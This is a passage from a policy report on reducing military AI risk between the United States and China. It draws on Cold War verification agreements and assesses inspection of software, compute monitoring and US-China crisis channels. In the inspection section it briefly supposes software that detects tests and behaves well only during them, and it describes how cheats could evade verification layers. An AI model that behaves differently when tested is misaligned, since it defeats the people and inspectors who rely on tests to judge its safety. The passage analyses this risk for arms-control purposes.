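Kahl proposed that the two countries exchange their principles and documents for testing AI in intelligence, command and weapons systems, but not the code. American officials already wanted such an exchange in 2024 (The Washington Times, 2024). Horowitz and Scharre compare it to the way the United States promotes strict legal reviews of new weapons without sharing its review of any particular weapon.

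Documents would show that a testing procedure exists, but not that anyone follows it. An armed force could hand over an impressive manual and still skip many of the tests to meet a deadline. The main drawback is the risk of helping the other side, more than the loss of secrets. Horowitz and Scharre point out that better testing would make a rival's weapons more reliable, and so more effective in a war. Each government has to decide whether it would rather face weapons that work reliably or ones that fail unpredictably.

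The scope for agreement probably depends on what the AI is used for. The American navy has good reason to want Chinese patrol boats to avoid collisions, recognise civilian ships and stop when told to, but much less reason to help them find American destroyers. An exchange could therefore start with navigation, lost communications and emergency stops, and leave out target recognition. It could also draw on the American-led framework of 2023 on responsible military AI. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (CNAS, 2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, notes that 54 other countries support the framework and suggests that the two presidents refresh its principles.

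### What inspection of software can establish

If a government did allow some inspection, the simplest kind would examine procedures and logs. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) proposed that autonomous weapons carry an event recorder like an airliner's, and that producers supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. A good log could show what the sensors detected, how the software classified it and whether an operator approved the response. But the weapon's owner controls the log and could edit it or hand over one from a different machine.

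A cryptographic fingerprint would make some of this cheating harder. It is a short string of characters calculated from a program, and changing any part of the program almost certainly changes the string. A navy could give the other side the fingerprint of its boats' software before deploying them, without revealing the code. After an accident, investigators could calculate the fingerprint of the software on board and compare the two. A match would show that the boat carried the declared program that day, but not that the program was safe or that other boats carried it.

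Inspectors could also watch the system run agreed test cases. If it fails each encounter independently with probability *q*, the probability that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 1% and *n* = 300, that is about 5%, so passing 300 tests without a failure is good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A fleet with 1,000 encounters a year could still have almost ten failures annually. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is practical only in a simulator.

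Even that result applies only if real encounters resemble the tests and the navy deploys the program it demonstrated. A navy that wanted to cheat could write software that detects the test and behaves well only during it. Nuclear inspectors had firmer evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how they used neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Researchers are trying to work out what the internal parts of neural networks do, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive.

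The most developed research on verification concerns the chips and data centres behind large AI models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into two parts: checking that a country's declared computing was what it claimed, and checking that it did no large-scale computing in secret. They propose six layers of evidence:

- security features inside the chips that record what they run;
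- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

If a developer declared a training run, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen pieces of it on a small computer cluster that both sides trust, and check that the results match. Power readings from the sensors would then show whether the data centre had done much more work than the declared run required. If it had, the inspectors would ask what the remaining chips had been doing. A cheat would look for the weakest part of the system, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of detecting it there.

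Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance soon, but that cheats could probably get round the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Scale is a larger limitation for military AI. Their methods are designed for work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and they acknowledge that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses. Monitoring a data centre could help confirm how a developer trained and tested the large model behind a planning tool, but it could not check a patrol boat's program that runs on a single onboard computer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has much the same limitation for weapons because it also covers the development of AI.

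None of these methods solves the problem that a navy can change the software after the inspectors leave. The closest thing to a solution would be a sealed device on each weapon that recorded the software's fingerprint each time the weapon started up. Both governments would have to trust the device, and the weapon's owner would have to believe that it was not also collecting secrets. Baker and colleagues list designing tamper-proof equipment for data centres as an open problem. Such equipment would be even harder to build for a weapon that spends weeks at sea under its owner's control.

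### A collision at sea

Stokes and Remler ask what would happen if one country's autonomous ship collided with another's. Suppose country A's uncrewed patrol vessel turns towards country B's frigate at night and hits it, killing two sailors. B's officers can tell what the vessel did from radar, video and recorded radio traffic, but not whether it malfunctioned, was hacked or was following A's orders to attack.

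In the first hour, A can use the incident channel to say that it did not order the collision and is investigating. B has little reason to believe this, but A can make the message more believable by ordering every vessel of the same type in the area to stop, which B can see. Stopping them does not show what caused the collision, but it reduces the danger either way. If the software is faulty, the other vessels probably share the fault, and if A did plan an attack, it cannot use those vessels to continue it while they are stopped.

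The investigation then depends on who has the wreck. If B recovers it, A will worry about exposing its software and may have designed the vessel to erase its memory on capture. That would protect A's secrets but look like destroying evidence. The two sides could reduce this conflict between transparency and security by agreeing beforehand on a sealed recorder that they would open together. It would store navigation data, incoming commands and the software's fingerprint, but no targeting code. Even good evidence would leave some doubt about the cause.

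| What investigators find | Most obvious explanation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The same software makes the same turn when they replay the sensor data | Malfunction | False signals fed to the sensors, or deliberately aggressive programming |
| The software's fingerprint differs from the deposited one | Hacking | An update that A did not declare |
| The recorder contains an outside command with a valid key | An order from A | An intruder with a stolen key |
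| The vessel's recorded position disagrees with the frigate's radar | Interference with satellite navigation | A faulty receiver |

The replay may be inconclusive, because the same AI model can give slightly different results from the same input. Baker and colleagues treat this as a technical problem for verification in general. If hacking were found, it might also be unclear who did it. A might accuse B of taking over the vessel to create an incident, and B would find it very hard to prove that it had not.

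A simple calculation shows how much the sealed recorder could matter. Suppose B initially puts the probability that A ordered the collision at 20%, and the recorder then shows a software fault. Such a record would turn up 80% of the time if A had given no order. If A had given one, it could have faked the record with probability *f*. By Bayes' rule, B should now put the probability of an order at

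0.2*f* / (0.2*f* + 0.8 × 0.8).

If a sealed recorder keeps *f* to 5%, the probability falls from 20% to about 1.5%. If A alone controls the record and could fake it 80% of the time, B learns nothing from it and the probability stays at 20%.

There is another possible explanation besides malfunction, hacking or an order to attack. Horowitz and Scharre point out that an autonomous system can work as programmed and still do something its commander would not have wanted. A's navy may have programmed its vessels to hold their course when challenged, expecting foreign ships to give way. In that case, somebody ashore chose a setting that made a collision likely without ordering one, and the vessel's recorder would not show what that person intended.

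Rules of behaviour would help here because B would not need to prove intent. If the vessel came within an agreed 500 metres without permission, A would have broken the rule, whether the cause was a fault, an intruder or a reckless setting. The agreement could then require A to pay compensation, keep similar vessels in port until it had corrected the problem, and explain the correction. B might still suspect an attack, but its leaders would have an alternative to retaliation.

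## How did Washington and Moscow make military risk reduction verifiable?

Four agreements from 1972 to 1987 show two ways of checking a rival's promises. Each side could mostly watch for itself whether the other kept promises about behaviour, such as how warships manoeuvre near each other. Promises about possession, such as the ban on intermediate-range missiles, required inspectors on the other's territory. The practices that relied on watching and notifying have outlasted most of those that relied on inspectors. They are also easier to adapt to AI, because people nearby can often see a machine behaving dangerously, whereas inspectors cannot count software as they count missiles.

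### Incidents at sea

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, their aircraft passed dangerously close, and each side made threatening moves against the other's ships. Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs needed only two nine-day negotiating sessions because they kept the discussion practical and away from political attention. US Navy Secretary John Warner and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement during President Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972.

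The rules, as the Federation of American Scientists summarises them, mostly require good seamanship. A ship watching the other navy must keep a safe distance, and ships must stay out of the other side's formations and use recognised signals when they manoeuvre nearby. Neither side may simulate an attack on the other's ships or aircraft, launch objects towards its ships or shine lights on their bridges. Each navy must warn ships when its submarines are exercising near them, and normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

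Each navy could check the other's compliance without inspectors, because the crew on the receiving end of a mock attack saw it happen and could record it with cameras and radar. The navies exchanged information about incidents through the naval attachés in each capital, and their delegations met once a year to review how the agreement was working. Naval officers could judge whether a captain had been reckless or merely clumsy, and could take the complaint back to their own fleet. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side had or what they carried.

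The main testimony that the agreement worked comes from John Lehman, Navy Secretary under President Reagan, who said in 1985 that incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". Lehman was expanding the American fleet to confront the Soviet one, so he had little reason to flatter Moscow. But his remark is a judgement rather than a count of incidents, and it does not separate the agreement's effect from that of other changes in how the two navies operated. Other governments evidently thought the idea worth copying, as the European Leadership Network lists eleven more NATO members, from Norway to Turkey, that signed incident agreements with the Soviet Union.

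By 2016 the two navies had held their 40th annual review, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). But the reviews could not restrain a government that wanted to take risks. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported several aggressive encounters with Russian ships and aircraft over the previous year, including two close ones with US warships in the Mediterranean within about a month. Admiral John Richardson, the head of the US Navy, said the US side had told the Russians at that June's meeting that such behaviour made a collision more likely. The navies met again in July 2019 to discuss the past year's encounters, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019). It is unclear whether they have continued to meet during the war in Ukraine.

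### Large exercises and the Stockholm Document

On land, one fear was that an army could prepare a surprise attack under cover of an exercise. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers was optional, and in the Soviet Union the promise covered only territory within 250 kilometres of its European borders. According to the U.S. State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, a new conference opened in January 1984 to produce verifiable measures that would apply as far east as the Ural Mountains.

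Delegates spent the first 18 months arguing about whether to issue general declarations, as Moscow preferred, or adopt concrete measures, as NATO wanted. A substantial agreement looked possible only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union signalled that it would accept on-site inspection. The delegates ran out of time, so they stopped the conference clock on the evening of 19 September and adopted the Stockholm Document on 22 September. Its main obligations increased with the size of the military exercise.

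| Forces taking part | What the host had to do |
|---|---|
| At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Give 42 days' notice |
| At least 17,000 troops | Also invite observers from every participating state |
| More than 40,000 troops | Announce the exercise a year ahead |
| More than 75,000 troops | Announce it two years ahead |

A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. Under the OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), the host had to reply within 24 hours of the request and admit the inspectors within 36. Up to four inspectors, with their own cameras and binoculars, could then survey the area for 48 hours from the ground, the air or both. The host could dispute the reasons for the visit but could not delay it by doing so. It could refuse an inspection only if it had already accepted three that year, or one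 that year from the same state.

The negotiators balanced transparency against security by barring inspectors from entering defence installations, naval vessels, military vehicles and aircraft. Inspectors could still count the tanks in a field, which was enough to judge whether a division was on the move. The text also made an exception for exercises called without warning to the troops. The host had to notify the other states only when such an exercise began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. This let armies practise sudden alerts, but it also gave an attacker a plausible excuse for the first three days. The right to demand an inspection reduced this risk, since inspectors could arrive halfway through that period.

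It was the first time the Soviet Union had accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* (1986). Joseph Schärli, who took part in the negotiations, later looked at 18 inspections and found that the reports suggested a general will to follow the rules, although there were occasional rumours that some visits had not respected their spirit. It is harder to show that the document made war less likely, because the Soviet Union had not launched a surprise attack on NATO before 1986 either. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, judged that the document reduced the "remote but still significant" risks of surprise attack. The reasoning is sound, because an attacker would have had to explain a large concentration of troops to foreign officers within a day and a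 half.

The participating states expanded the measures in the Vienna Documents of 1990 and 1992, according to IFSH (1997), a Hamburg peace research institute. The most recent version dates from 2011. In *Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation* (2026), NATO accuses Russia of failing to adhere to it and of using the Covid-19 pandemic as a pretext. Russia also left the Open Skies treaty on observation flights in 2021, a year after the United States, and the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in 2023. Notice and observers can prevent a war that begins with a misread exercise, but they cannot stop a government that has decided to fight. Much of the world watched Russian troops gather around Ukraine for months before the invasion of February 2022.

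### The risk reduction centres

In 1982 Warner, by then a senator, and his colleague Sam Nunn proposed "crisis control centers" in Washington and Moscow to exchange information about missile launches, nuclear accidents and incidents at sea. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev asked experts to study the idea in 1985, and their foreign ministers signed an agreement in September 1987. The two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one at the State Department and the other at the Soviet defence ministry, began work on 1 April 1988.

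Despite the senators' original name for them, the centres have mostly handled routine treaty business. They send data on each side's weapons and advance notice of inspections, missile launches and major exercises. According to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012), they exchanged 1,800 treaty messages in their first nine months, or six or seven a day, nearly all of them about the INF Treaty. They exchanged over 1,800 more under New START by the end of 2011. According to the State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, the American centre runs three eight-hour shifts, follows written procedures for each kind of message and must always have a Russian speaker on duty.

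This routine also made the line useful for messages that no treaty required. On 11 September 2001, American forces went to their highest alert level. A Russian officer who saw only the alert might have taken it as preparation for an attack. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre, which already had a working line and translators, to tell Moscow that the alert was a response to a national emergency and was not directed at Russia.

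Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow warn each other before launching intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missiles. These notices are also fairly easy to check, because both countries watch for launches with satellites and radar. Each can compare the notices with what it detects, and a long-range launch without a notice would stand out.

The system still works, at least for launches. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin's spokesman said Russia had no obligation to announce a missile of that range, but that its centre had sent an automated warning 30 minutes beforehand (TASS, *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*). The Pentagon confirmed that it had received notice, according to FDD's Long War Journal (2026), which could not establish whether Russia also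 gave notice before firing another Oreshnik in January 2026. Days after the Dnipro strike, Russia's deputy foreign minister said Moscow would keep announcing test launches to avoid "dangerous mistakes", according to a Reuters story in Nukta (2024).

The notices have also continued since New START ended. In May 2026, three months after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said it had notified Washington before testing its Sarmat intercontinental missile, as RTHK's *Russia tests 'world's most powerful missile system'* (2026) reported. In August, the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) found that both governments were still fulfilling the 1988 agreement, and the Russian Foreign Ministry said the same in a statement carried by the state outlet RT. But the centres have lost much of their original work, because the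 INF Treaty and New START, which generated thousands of their messages, have both ended.

The Dnipro warning is better evidence of the system's value than the number of messages. Russia sent it during a war, about a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead, when American officers might otherwise have had to guess where the missile was going. But the warning also suited Moscow, which wanted the strike to frighten Western governments without provoking a nuclear response. A channel is most likely to keep working when relations are bad if the sender benefits from each message as much as the receiver does.

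### Missiles that inspectors could count

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 was much more demanding. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had aimed its mobile SS-20 missiles at Western Europe and, after long bargaining among the allies, NATO had responded by deploying American missiles there. Missiles this close to their targets left leaders on both sides very little time to judge a warning. The negotiations began to make progress after Gorbachev took power in March 1985, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

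The two countries had to destroy 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The shorter-range missiles, which could fly up to 1,000 kilometres, had to be destroyed within 18 months and the rest by 1 June 1991. About half, 979 Soviet and 430 American, were in storage or otherwise not deployed. A satellite watching launch sites could easily have missed those, so each side had to declare what missiles it owned and where they were, and let the other check the list.

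*Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a summary on the reference site Atomic Archive, lists five types of on-site inspection. Inspectors first checked each site against the declared inventories. They then watched the other side destroy its missiles, confirmed that it had closed the old bases, and could return at short notice in later years. Each country could also keep inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants, and the Soviet Union chose the one in Magna, Utah.

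Roland Lajoie, the American general who first ran the inspection agency, led a team to the Kapustin Yar test range to watch an early SS-20 elimination. Lajoie recalls in *The INF Treaty* that the Soviets opened both ends of the missile's canister so his inspectors could take measurements and confirm what it was.

*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Joseph Harahan's official history, reports that in three years Americans carried out more than 400 inspections of Soviet sites and missiles, and the Soviets more than 230 of American ones. The Federation of American Scientists keeps the chapter with these totals online. American teams watched every Soviet elimination, including all 654 SS-20s, the last of which the Soviets blew up in May 1991. This is much firmer evidence than exists for the other three agreements, because the missiles were demonstrably destroyed. The reduction in nuclear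 danger is less certain, since both countries kept thousands of longer-range warheads, but leaders no longer had to worry about this class of missile arriving within minutes.

A complete ban was easier to check than a limit would have been. If a treaty allows 100 missiles, an inspector who finds one in a forest has to establish whether it is the 101st. If it allows none, the missile itself is the violation. A large secret force was also harder to hide than a small one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other side has a 2% chance each year of spotting any given hidden missile, independently of the rest. The chance of spotting at least one of *n* missiles is then

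1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is about 18% for ten missiles and 87% for a hundred. A few hidden missiles might escape notice, but they would add little to an arsenal of thousands of warheads. A cheat who wanted a real advantage had to accept a high risk of discovery.

The inspections ended in 2001, but the ban remained. Washington later accused Russia of developing and deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Moscow denied this, saying the missile's range was too short for the treaty to apply. The treaty's commission took up the dispute and met again in December 2017, but the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* shows that it made little progress. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, and NATO holds Russia solely responsible. Continuing the old inspections might not have prevented this, because they covered declared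 sites and known types of missile. A new missile's range is also hard to judge from the outside, even up close.

Both countries are now returning to the weapons they gave up. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports that Moscow ended its voluntary restraint in August 2025, citing American deployment plans. That December it sent Oreshnik missiles to Belarus, according to CSIS. In September 2026 Russia condemned the reported delivery to Norway of an American launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Its Foreign Ministry said such steps "reset to zero" the conditions for talks with Washington on strategic issues, as The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported.

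### What carries over to AI

The INF method depended on physical features that software lacks. Inspectors could measure an SS-20 missile, watch it explode and then monitor the factory that might have built a replacement. A navy that deletes a banned targeting program in front of inspectors may have kept another copy. With software, the risk of discovery also no longer grows with the size of the violation. A state that hid a hundred missiles instead of ten gave its rival far more to find, but a state that copies a program from ten drones to a thousand leaves nothing new for a satellite to photograph.

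| Agreement | What a violation looked like | Who could detect it | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea | A mock attack or a near miss | The crew on the spot | An uncrewed boat charging at a frigate |
| Stockholm Document | A large exercise without notice | Inspectors and satellites | A large drone exercise without notice |
| Launch notices | A missile launch without notice | Warning satellites and radar | A drone crossing a border with no message to explain it |
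| INF Treaty | A hidden missile | Inspectors and satellites | A hidden copy of a banned program, which nobody outside may ever see |

The 1972 ban on simulated attacks would help with uncrewed patrol boats whose software might mistake a sharp turn for an attack run. The software would have fewer chances to make that mistake if neither side's boats made such turns near the other's. Some of the 1972 wording would have to change, because captains could judge a "safe distance" for themselves, but a programmer needs a number, such as 500 metres.

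Annual reviews could work better for software than they did for captains. In 1973 an admiral who accepted a complaint had to change the habits of hundreds of officers, some of whom enjoyed the confrontations. A navy that accepts a complaint about its boats' software can correct the whole fleet with one update, and the other side can see the following year whether the boats behave differently. But a bad update spreads just as fast, so a year may be too long to wait between meetings.

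The Stockholm rules suggest how observers could watch an exercise without learning how the weapons work. Governments could set a threshold of, say, 200 drones, give 42 days' notice of any larger exercise, and let observers watch the drones fly but not inspect the inside of them. The observers would learn how many drones there were, how closely they flew together and whether they stopped on command, but not whether they could choose their own targets.

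The centres' daily message traffic is the most useful precedent for the incident channel that Washington and Beijing have promised. A line reserved for AI emergencies might go unused for months, and by the time someone needed it, the duty officers might have moved on or forgotten the procedure. If the line also carried the notices of AI exercises that Kahl suggested, the staff would stay in practice. Lonergan also looks to Cold War confidence-building for lessons about the channel, but notes that both the technology and the geopolitics differ.

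These Cold War methods do not cover decision-support software, because a headquarters that relies too heavily on a flawed prediction looks the same from outside as one that does not, until it gives an order. The same is true of most AI in nuclear command. The methods suit machines that move where others can watch them, so they address a large share of the possible accidents but not some of the most dangerous ones.

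### Did the agreements matter, or only better relations?

A sceptic could argue that these agreements resulted from better relations and did little by themselves. The dates give this view a good deal of support. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev were pursuing détente when their navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The other three agreements date from 1986 and 1987, after Gorbachev had come to power, so one change of leadership in Moscow may explain all three. On this view, governments can reach such agreements only when their relations are already good enough that they hardly need them.

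Some of the agreements survived when relations soured, though, which suggests that they were more than symptoms of good relations. The early 1980s were among the worst years of the Cold War, yet in 1983 Lehman said that naval relations were "getting better rather than worse". Russia still announces its missile launches during the war in Ukraine, but it refused New START inspections and stopped adhering to the Vienna Document. Four agreements and their successors are too few to prove that agreements without inspections last longer, but it makes sense that they would. A government can refrain from mock attacks or send a launch notice without trusting the other side, whereas inspections require it to open some of its most sensitive sites when it most fears what inspectors might learn.

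The ideas also came before relations improved. The American navy proposed talks during the Vietnam War, four years before the 1972 agreement. Nunn and Warner suggested their centres because tension was rising, five years before the two governments agreed to them. NATO proposed its package of measures in Stockholm a week after the conference opened, more than two and a half years before Moscow accepted inspections. In each case, a deal had to wait until political leaders wanted one, but they could then move quickly because officials had already done much of the work.

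The INF Treaty depended on Gorbachev's thaw, but it probably also contributed something to later cooperation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes it as an example for later agreements on strategic missiles and on conventional forces in Europe. At the end of the eliminations, Medvedev, the Soviet general in charge of his country's inspections, predicted that the coming START treaty would build on the same precedents: "The tracks are already made." By then both sides had trained inspectors, escorts and translators, and had seen that hundreds of visits could take place without a disaster. Good relations alone would not have given them this practical experience.

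## Did similar arrangements work with China, or in cyberspace?

American and Chinese officers have had a forum for discussing safety at sea since 1998 and written rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft since 2014. Both arrangements were still running in November 2026. They have been much less useful in emergencies. Chinese officials were slow to respond after a collision in 2001, cancelled the safety meetings in August 2022 to punish Washington, and refused a call after the balloon incident of 2023.

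Two agreements on hacking also have a mixed record. One set up US-Russian cyber hotlines, which carried at least one serious warning, but it did not require either side to limit its hacking. The other was a 2015 pledge by China. Detected Chinese hacking of foreign organisations fell sharply around that time, though the reasons are disputed, and within about three years American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge.

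### Meetings and rules for ships and aircraft

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 provided for regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air. Unlike the US-Soviet naval agreement of 1972, it contained no rules of behaviour.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 110 kilometres from Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador and a former commander of US forces in the Pacific, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after Washington said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the landing. According to a commentary on the Taiwanese site Yam News (2026), the lack of an immediate means of communication prolonged the crisis. That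 can't be the whole explanation, because a hotline had linked the two presidents since 1998. Chinese officials probably did not want to talk until their leaders had decided what to say.

Obama and Xi announced two memoranda in November 2014. One encouraged each military to notify the other of major activities, such as new defence policies, and to invite observers to exercises. The other set rules for encounters between ships, including a warning against simulated attacks. The two sides added rules for aircraft in 2015. Neither memorandum was legally binding.

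An uncrewed craft tested these arrangements in December 2016, when a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea near the US survey ship that had launched it. The Americans asked for it back by radio, and the Chinese crew acknowledged the call but sailed off with the drone. Beijing returned it five days later, after diplomats and defence officials got involved. The crews could communicate, but that didn't stop the seizure. With no lives at stake, the two governments could wait five days, but they might not have that long if an uncrewed boat were armed.

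The number of risky encounters in the air also changed while the rules stayed the same. The Pentagon counted more than 180 dangerous or coercive Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the whole previous decade. Its officials reported fewer after Biden and Xi met that November. The change more likely came from instructions to Chinese pilots than from the rules. This suggests that Beijing can make its forces comply when it wants to, but that the memorandum alone was not enough to make it do so.

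### Do safety rules invite more patrols?

Chinese officials have a serious objection to rules for safe encounters. American ships and aircraft operate near China far more often than Chinese ones do near the United States, so such rules can look like permission for patrols that Beijing wants to end. In 2023 the defence minister, Li Shangfu, said the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and military aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace. *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (2024), by the arms control specialists Ulrich Kühn and Heather Williams, cites the same complaint in a Chinese working paper, which said that "crisis prevention should take precedence over crisis management".

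The objection has some logic. Suppose the two air forces meet 1,000 times a year and one encounter in 10,000 ends in a collision, so they collide once a decade on average. If safety rules halve the danger of each encounter and American commanders respond by doubling their flights, collisions will be just as frequent, and China will have twice as many American aircraft near its coast.

This objection holds only if fear of accidents limits the number of flights. American commanders probably care more about their intelligence needs and the number of aircraft they have. Chinese warships also sail near Alaska and Guam, so the same rules protect Chinese crews. The objection is more persuasive for uncrewed craft, because sending them puts no crew at risk and a navy may deploy many more of them. Beijing could read a rule that American boats must stay 500 metres from Chinese warships as permission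 to operate just outside that distance. The text could say that it does not affect either side's claims about where the other may operate. That would make it easier for Beijing to sign, but it would not end the patrols that Beijing objects to.

### Contact as a reward

The United States complains that Beijing treats military contact as a favour and withdraws it when angry. A telephone link between the two defence ministries opened in 2008, but either side could decline a call. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had used its hotlines, they had rung for hours in an empty room.

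China cancelled three channels after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Yam News lists them as talks between theatre commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings. No dispute over safety prompted the cancellations. The meetings also protected China's own pilots and sailors, but Beijing gave them up, presumably because it thought Washington valued the meetings more.

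The two governments were still rebuilding contact when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day. The Chinese defence ministry refused, saying the shooting had not created "a proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Hotlines are meant for tense moments like this, but the two sides saw them differently. Washington saw a call as a way to manage a dispute, while Beijing seems to have thought that taking one would signal that the dispute was over, or at least that it accepted what the Americans had done.

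Contacts resumed slowly after the summit of November 2023. Austin spoke to the new Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, in April 2024, as Robertson (2024) reported in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*. In November 2024, Dong refused to meet him, which Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, called the first such breakdown in a year. Only days earlier, Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, so agreement between leaders on one subject did not protect contact on another. The two militaries still held their annual maritime safety meeting that month, so Beijing had publicly punished Washington without stopping talks between the officers who deal with collisions.

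### Which channels work in late 2026?

By the end of 2026 the two militaries were talking fairly often.

| Channel | Latest reported meeting | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime consultations | Shanghai, 18–20 November 2026 | How well each side followed the encounter rules |
| Crisis communication working group | Washington, 2–3 November 2026 | Additional channels and faster communication |
| Theatre commanders | Victoria, Canada, around 1 September 2026 | Contact between the commanders responsible for the waters around Taiwan |
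| Defence policy talks | Washington, 15–16 December 2025 | A wider range of military contacts |

The Shanghai meeting was the second in the maritime series that year, after one in Hawaii in May, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that officers reviewed a year of experience with the encounter rules and discussed topics for 2027. Neither account mentions uncrewed boats, but this forum would be a natural place to raise them because its members already examine close encounters and would not need a new agreement to start.

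Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon policy official, led the US delegation at the crisis communication meeting, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese one. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) says they discussed further channels and ways to communicate quickly. The American account calls the group annual, but the Chinese defence ministry counted this as its fourth meeting, in remarks carried by Xinhua. The group first met in 2020, so it has evidently missed several years.

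Yam News reported that the Canadian meeting, between Admiral Samuel Paparo and General Yang Zhibin, was the first between theatre commanders in two years. They would command many of the forces involved in a clash near Taiwan, so a working line of communication between them might matter more than one between ministers.

Contact between ministers is less regular. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dong for about 75 minutes in Malaysia in October 2025, and said afterwards that they had agreed to set up channels "to deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise", The Watch reported. Hegseth then joined Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, the first time a defence secretary had accompanied a president to China, but he and Dong do not seem to have met separately. CSIS thinks this is probably because Washington has long avoided treating China's defence minister as its defence secretary's equal,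 which would mean that American protocol also limits contact. The Chinese ministry did not confirm a possible visit by Hegseth when asked about one on 13 November.

American officials want these contacts to continue even when relations worsen. The Pentagon's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* records that its official for China, Alvaro Smith, asked for a wider range of communication. In mid-2026, in *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*, he spoke of repairing a "once-broken" channel and wanted communication to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics". By contrast, the Chinese statements on both November meetings present them as carrying out what the two presidents had agreed, which implies that the reason for meeting would disappear if the presidents fell out.

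The promised memorandum on crisis communication could give the contacts a firmer basis. According to Yam News, the American list of results from September's summit does not mention it, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) noted that the Chinese statement gave little detail. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profile (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that divisions within the US administration were slowing the talks. Neither government appears to have announced a signing by early December. Washington, which complained for years that Beijing would not talk, may now be the side delaying the memorandum.

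Russia has also joined the dialogue, but only at leader level. On 19 November, the day Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, the two also held a three-way summit with Russia. Global Times reports that Xi used it to call for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms, and that the three leaders issued a declaration committing themselves to strategic stability. Global Times describes principles but mentions no new communication line or commitment on AI.

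The United States and China are using their crisis channels, but these remain largely untested because the two countries have not had a public crisis on the scale of the balloon incident since they restored contact. The meetings held in 2026 do not show that a Chinese officer would answer the phone in the first hour after a collision.

### The US-Russian cyber hotlines

Hacking resembles accidents with military AI more closely than missile launches do. The victim may be unable to tell who was responsible or what they intended.

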